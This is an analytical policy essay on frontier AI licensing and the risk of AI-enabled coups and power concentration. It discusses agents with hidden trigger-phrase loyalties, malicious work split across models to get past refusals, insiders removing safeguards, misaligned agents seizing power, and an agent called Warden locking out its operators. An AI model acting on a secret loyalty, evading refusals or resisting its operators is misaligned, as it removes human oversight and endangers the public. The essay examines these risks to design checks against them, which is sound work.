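Anthropic has faced this charge repeatedly. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto adviser, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Nextgov, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025). In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker went further on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. According to Fortune (2026), Baker claimed, on hearsay from people he trusted, that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. The Washington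 Examiner opinion column *Anthropic Armageddon* argues instead that a man with so much money at stake deserves some scepticism when he asks for aggressive regulation.

Amodei replied to Baker in a post on X on 15 August. Fortune (2026) reported that he rejected as false the choice between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely. He noted that people in Silicon Valley tend to equate regulation with capture and capture with concentrated power, while many people elsewhere see regulation as a limit on companies. He didn't fully accept either view and wrote that the answer depends on what the regulation contains. He thought critics underrate "the decentralizing power of objective and fair institutional processes", which he roughly compared to the courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist.

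The analogy helps his case if an AI regulator would resemble a good court. Such a court publishes its rules, gives reasons, hears both sides and lets the loser appeal, so a small company can beat a large one. A regulator that worked this way could stop Anthropic as readily as anyone else. But his reply doesn't show that an AI regulator would, and the June order was a letter that gave almost no reasons.

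Amodei's own proposals leave much to an agency's judgement. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the agency would set the capability thresholds, for which he suggests no values, and could extend the waiting period before a company uses a new model to improve the next one. If the agency gave one company 60 days and its rival 120, it could decide who led the industry. A law could reduce this risk by requiring the agency to apply the same period to comparable models and to publish its reasons for any extension.

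In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) presents the accusation of regulatory capture as a harm to Anthropic that comes from advocating regulation. The company could be harmed by the accusation and still gain overall. Whether it does depends on the text of the law, and critics could test a draft by asking whether a well-funded newcomer with good security could get a licence within a reasonable time.

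### How a few people could take over a state

In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball argues that AI could end rulers' dependence on their citizens. He observes that rulers, even dictators, have always needed people to fight for them, staff their offices and pay their taxes. Autonomous weapons could do the fighting, AI agents could run the offices, and data centres could produce the revenue. Citizens would then have much less to bargain with, even if they still voted. Ball co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating developers by their spending and now leads a team at OpenAI, though the essay gives only his own views.

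Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine what this might mean for a deliberate seizure of power. They consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computers. They think that the most likely plotters are the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officers, and that a coup could occur even in an established democracy. The summary in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* lists three things that would make a coup easier.

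Institutional leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone. People who take part in a coup may warn somebody out of conscience, fear or concern for their families. If a plotter needs 200 officers and officials, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of giving the plan away, the chance that it stays secret is under 2 per cent. If loyal AI agents replace all but ten of those people, the chance of secrecy rises to 82 per cent.

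The agents could also have secret loyalties. An engineer might train Warden to behave well for everyone but obey one person when given a particular signal. The army, the tax office and the opposition could all buy it, test it and find nothing wrong. If the signal was a phrase of six words from a list of 7,776, testing the agent's answers would be nearly useless. There are about 2 × 10^23 such phrases, and trying a million of them every second would take seven billion years. Inspectors would do better to look at how the company trained the agent and who could change the training data.

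The remaining danger is that only a few people have the abilities a coup requires. Davidson and colleagues distinguish concentration between AI projects from concentration within the leading ones. A limit on builders directly increases concentration between projects, and security can increase it within the leading ones. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. This makes theft harder, but it may also reduce the number of employees who can see what those models are doing. A company could reduce this side effect by letting some people read the logs but not copy the weights or change the model.

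A coup would be risky for the plotter as well. A plotter who had replaced people with AI agents would have few people left to check the agents, and a misaligned agent could take power for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, though one who expects prison if a rival wins may accept it.

Rose Hadshar told Qureshi in an interview that power could also concentrate without a coup, through gradual changes that leave a small elite in practical control of the world's main political and economic decisions. A government might hand one ministry after another to AI agents from the same company, each time for a sensible reason, and find ten years later that it couldn't run the country without them.

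*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* proposes a definition that covers both routes. One actor or a small group must severely disempower most people, and the disempowerment must become entrenched and self-sustaining. A company with high prices and a 70 per cent market share doesn't meet this definition, and neither does a president who breaks the law for a year and then loses an election.

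### An estimate of 23 per cent

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by LessWrong forum user nonplus (2026), tries to quantify these routes. It appeared in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026 and puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent.

The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who saw a 50 per cent chance of both happening would get 11.5 per cent from these routes, plus any risk of the same outcome if either assumption failed. The estimate comes partly from the author's gut feeling and partly from a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. The author gives wide ranges, and there are no past takeovers of this kind to check them against.

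More than half of the risk involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, either an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI or a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company. Routes involving only a company's leader add up to about 8 per cent. nonplus rates these lower mainly because a company must get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

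Under the assumption about alignment, safety rules that make alignment more likely also raise the chance that a few people take control. Suppose superintelligence is certain to arrive, any misaligned system causes a disaster, and the 23 per cent applies whenever alignment succeeds. If good rules raise the chance of success from 50 to 80 per cent, the chance of a disaster from misalignment falls from 50 to 20 per cent. The chance that a few people take control rises from 11.5 to 18.4 per cent, because there are more cases in which AI obeys them. On these invented figures, the rules are still well worth having, since the combined risk falls from 61.5 to 38.4 per cent. But nearly half of the remaining risk comes from people taking control, which alignment does nothing to reduce.

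### What a licensing power adds

The company routes stay at 8 per cent because the government can see what a company is doing and stop it. Licensing would strengthen that ability by adding inspections and the power to revoke a licence. But the same powers would help a head of government who wanted an alliance with a leading company. That leader could offer to renew the company's licence in return for its help, or threaten to revoke it, which would be simpler than ordering a march on parliament.

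If licensing halved the 8 per cent to 4 but raised the other 15 per cent by about a quarter, the gain would disappear. Nobody can measure either effect, but the comparison shows that a licensing law could fail even if it worked perfectly against companies.

Restricting who may build highly capable AI systems could help or hinder foreign autocracies. A year-long approval process might give an autocracy time to catch up, but strict security conditions might prevent it from catching up by stealing a model.

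But a president can put pressure on AI companies without a licensing law. In 2026 the American government used existing powers to ban Anthropic from the Pentagon and cut off access to two of its models. A law that required reasons, deadlines and a hearing could reduce the president's freedom to act if it replaced or limited those powers, but would increase it if it only added licensing to them.

Which of these happens depends on the details of the law. A board would be harder to use against an opponent if its members served long fixed terms and the president couldn't dismiss them at will, though American courts may not allow Congress to protect them in this way. The law could also apply to the government's own agents. If companies needed a licence to build a hunter but the army didn't, the rules would remove the army's competitors.

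### Testing the checks

Supporters of limits have proposed several ways to hold the builders and the licensing authority accountable. The table compares six of them with the three mechanisms Davidson and colleagues describe.

| Check | Agents replace human helpers | Secret loyalties | Few people have access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several licensed builders | Little effect | Rivals can test each other's models | Helps if no builder has a clear lead |
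| Allied public-private project | Officials of several states can object | More inspectors, but one model to corrupt | Leaves fewer projects |
| International consortium | No single leader gives the orders | More inspectors, but one model to corrupt | Depends on who holds the computers |
| Outside evaluators | Can raise the alarm | Help if they can inspect the training | Widen knowledge more than control |
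| Court approval | Works while officials obey judges | Little effect | Can overturn unfair refusals |
| Agents that refuse | Restores part of the missing check | A disloyal agent can pretend to refuse | Fails if insiders can retrain the agent |

### Several builders

The argument for allowing several builders is that none would dare to attack the others, which is true only while they are closely matched. Suppose one company's agent fights four rivals in turn. If it has an even chance of winning each fight, its chance of beating all four is about 6 per cent. That rises to 66 per cent if its chance in each fight is 90 per cent, and to 96 per cent if it is 99 per cent.

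A lead of one generation might be enough for that. GPT-6 Astra reliably succeeded on AISI's Zero Energy range, where GPT-5.6 Sol had reliably failed, though no agent was defending the range. The four weaker companies could improve their chances by defending together. A law could encourage this by allowing them to share warnings about attacks, which they might otherwise hesitate to do because of competition rules.

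Kaushik Basu, in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, uses history to argue for having more than one holder of a dangerous technology. Atomic bombs have been used in war only when the United States alone had them, and Basu thinks restraint took hold only after the Soviet Union and others acquired their own. This is a single case, and that restraint nearly failed in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Nuclear deterrence also relies on each side being able to strike back after an attack, and a hunter that quietly disabled its rivals would remove that ability.

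Different builders could also supply different branches of a government. Hadshar told Qureshi that she was excited by the idea of giving several branches access to the best AI systems. A court could then have its own agent examine what the president's agents had done. If the court, the parliament and the president all bought from the same company, a secret loyalty in that company's systems could affect all three, so each should probably use a different supplier.

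All of this depends on the builders being independent. If five companies' licences expire on the same day and one official decides whether to renew them, all five may give in to that official at once. Staggered renewals and a right of appeal would help a little. Owners in different countries would help more, since no single government could then threaten every builder.

### Joint projects

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes starting with national rules that require companies first to notify the government of large training runs and eventually to get its approval. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, would check that each country enforced its rules. Countries that failed the check could not import advanced chips.

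Frontier training could move to a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, working at heavily guarded sites. Belfield thinks such a project could be safer, more peaceful and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single state. Security is a large part of the argument, because one well-guarded site is easier to protect than several with mediocre security. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 met the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop criminal syndicates and its own disloyal staff.

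The plan would begin with a pilot, increase the investment if that went well, and later "fold in remaining projects". If the allies started with four frontier projects, folding in the other three would leave one. The plan would therefore create the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. In return, it would improve control inside the remaining project, because officials from several countries could watch the training for signs of tampering and a plot would need more people. But if those internal checks failed, nobody outside the project would have a comparable system to resist with.

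American leadership adds to the problem, because a president who controlled the sites could dismiss the allied inspectors and keep the model. The allies would struggle to build another, because the same plan would let the coalition withhold chips. Having so few companies in the chip supply chain makes the rules easier to enforce but also easier to abuse. Belfield points out that many stages of the chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods on the main nuclear export list.

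An international consortium without a leading member would be harder for one person to capture, but its members would still have to decide who can give orders to the agents that hunt rogue AIs. If any member can veto an order, the agents may go unused while a rogue AI spreads, just as vetoes often keep the UN Security Council from acting in a war. If a majority is enough, the majority could use the agents against the minority. One compromise is to require many votes to approve an attack but let any single member stop it.

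The computers also have to be in some country. Suppose five countries jointly own Warden and keep it in Texas. They could encrypt the stored weights and divide the key so that at least three of the five must agree to unlock them. That protects the weights in storage, but the chips need usable weights while Warden is running, and soldiers could seize the building then. Splitting the system between two continents would make a seizure harder but slow the agent down.

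A consortium could itself be the small group that people fear. The estimate by nonplus uses a threshold of 25 people, so twenty heads of government who agreed to rule the world with a shared hunter would fall below it. This is less likely than a plot by one leader, because twenty rulers rarely agree and some of them will lose elections. The possibility is still a reason to put parliaments and courts in the chain of command as well as presidents.

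### Evaluators and a research commons

Outside evaluators can counter secrecy by informing people who might stop Warden, though they can't stop it themselves. Asawa and Gonzalez doubt that current evaluations do much of this, because the companies decide who gets access and when, what evaluators may examine, and how much they may publish. An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill for the next contract has a reason to be lenient.

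The White House accord of September 2026 didn't change this. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority receives the reports or can punish anyone. A chief executive plotting with a president would have little to fear from an auditor who reported to the chief executive's own board.

Amodei's principles would go further and give evaluators access similar to an employee's. Diario TI compares this to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the institution. To detect secret loyalties, these evaluators would need to see the training data, the record of who changed it and the model versions that are not released to customers. They would also need a safe way to report to more than one body, because an agency that the president controls may not pass on a report about the president's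 own agents. According to Diario TI, the mandatory tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. An official could interpret national security to include a coup by the government, but it would be better for a law meant to cover such a coup to mention it explicitly.

The public body also needs enough experts to understand what it reads. Asawa and Gonzalez argue that regulation will fail if nearly everyone who understands frontier models works for the companies. They note that although nuclear weapons designs were secret, independent scientists knew enough of the physics to warn the public and argue with the government. They think that fewer and fewer outsiders could do this for AI.

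Konwinski proposes a research commons to fill the gap. It would bring together researchers from many institutions and give them frontier-scale computing, access to the best models, and money from governments, companies and charities. He fears a "permissioned frontier", where a scientist can do leading work only by joining one of a few secretive companies. He cites the internet as a precedent, since it grew out of a research network with open protocols even though telephone and computer companies had good reason to prefer closed ones.

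Asawa and Gonzalez want similar institutions, which they suggest should share knowledge without always publishing model weights. They also accept that nobody knows how to keep safeguards in place on a published model. They thank Konwinski for comments on their draft, so the two essays are not entirely independent.

A commons would probably be better at informing people than at countering force. Konwinski concedes that it could not match the largest companies' budgets, and hopes that scarcity will push its researchers towards new ideas. If its agents are a generation behind, they won't stop the leading company's hunter. But its researchers could examine a licensed model for hidden loyalties, advise a court, or tell a parliament that an official's excuse made no technical sense. They would need money that neither the companies nor the president could cut off at short notice, which is why Asawa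 and Gonzalez want permanent backing from several kinds of funder.

A commons with full access to frontier models would also be one more place from which a model could escape or be stolen. It could reduce this risk by having researchers study a model on the developer's own guarded computers. But if the developer could still choose the researchers, the commons would be no more independent than today's evaluators.

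A regulator is a weak check on an AI agent's owner if the agent can read or alter the regulator's files, so public bodies need to secure their own systems. Görgen writes that OpenAI confirmed its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Commerce would run several of the licensing schemes now before Congress.

### Judges

Court approval works best against an unfair licensing authority. If officials refuse a licence to a company whose owner backed the opposition, a judge can ask for their reasons and compare the case with others. The company has money, lawyers and a strong motive to sue.

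Favouritism is harder to challenge in court. When an official wrongly grants a licence to a friend, the public is harmed, and American courts often refuse to hear people whose injury is the same as everyone else's. Congress could let state attorneys general, competitors or a public advocate challenge such decisions. Anthropic's October draft, by contrast, would let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to stop a model.

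A judge also depends on other people to carry out a ruling. Marshals, soldiers and civil servants obey courts partly out of habit and partly because they expect their colleagues to. Ball takes his title from James Madison, who doubted in the 1780s that "parchment barriers", or written limits on power, would hold back people who wanted it. If agents did most of the government's work, a ruling that those agents ignored would have little force. A court order would be easier to enforce if the data centre's operators had a physical switch to cut Warden's power and a legal duty to use it on receiving the order, whatever the president said.

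Ball doesn't conclude that everyone should have the most powerful AI, because he thinks a world in which any malicious person could easily harm millions would also have the balance wrong. He wants collective action on the gravest risks to be as narrow as possible, and the law to favour individuals and small organisations where it can. His essay offers more principles than mechanisms, and as an OpenAI employee he has some interest in concluding that the remedy requires much less than dispersing what OpenAI owns.

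### Agents that refuse

A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and developers could try to train agents to refuse in a similar way to help anyone seize power illegally. Of the six checks, this one deals most directly with the loss of human helpers, because those carrying out the plotter's orders could again refuse.

Warden would have to recognise a coup. An order to shut down parliament's network on election night is suspicious, but an order to disconnect a server in the same building because a rogue AI is using it may be proper, and Warden may be unable to check whether that reason is true. A plotter could also divide the work so that each agent received only a harmless-looking part, much as researchers have split malicious programming tasks between two models.

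Someone must also decide which government orders the rule treats as illegitimate. If the company decides, its engineers gain a veto over an elected government, and if the government decides, the rule may not apply to the government. A law could list a few orders that nearly everyone would agree are illegitimate, such as disabling the courts, the legislature or the counting of votes, and require a second branch of government to approve anything close to them.

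The greatest weakness of a rule against coups is that people with full access to the agent can change it. AISI and OpenAI both ran tests with safeguards switched off, so versions without them already exist. An insider could remove the rule in the same way, or train an agent to refuse everyone except one person. The company could require several people from different departments to approve any change to the rule, and store a record of each change outside the company. This would restore some of the human cooperation that a coup used to need.

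Refusing an order is also safer than resisting one. If Warden may lock out its operators whenever it believes a coup is under way, it can also lock them out by mistake, as it did on the night of the failed update. An agent that only declines, and still lets people switch it off, avoids that danger. But a plotter can then switch it off and use another, so a rule requiring refusal would have to cover every agent capable of carrying out a coup, including those the army builds.
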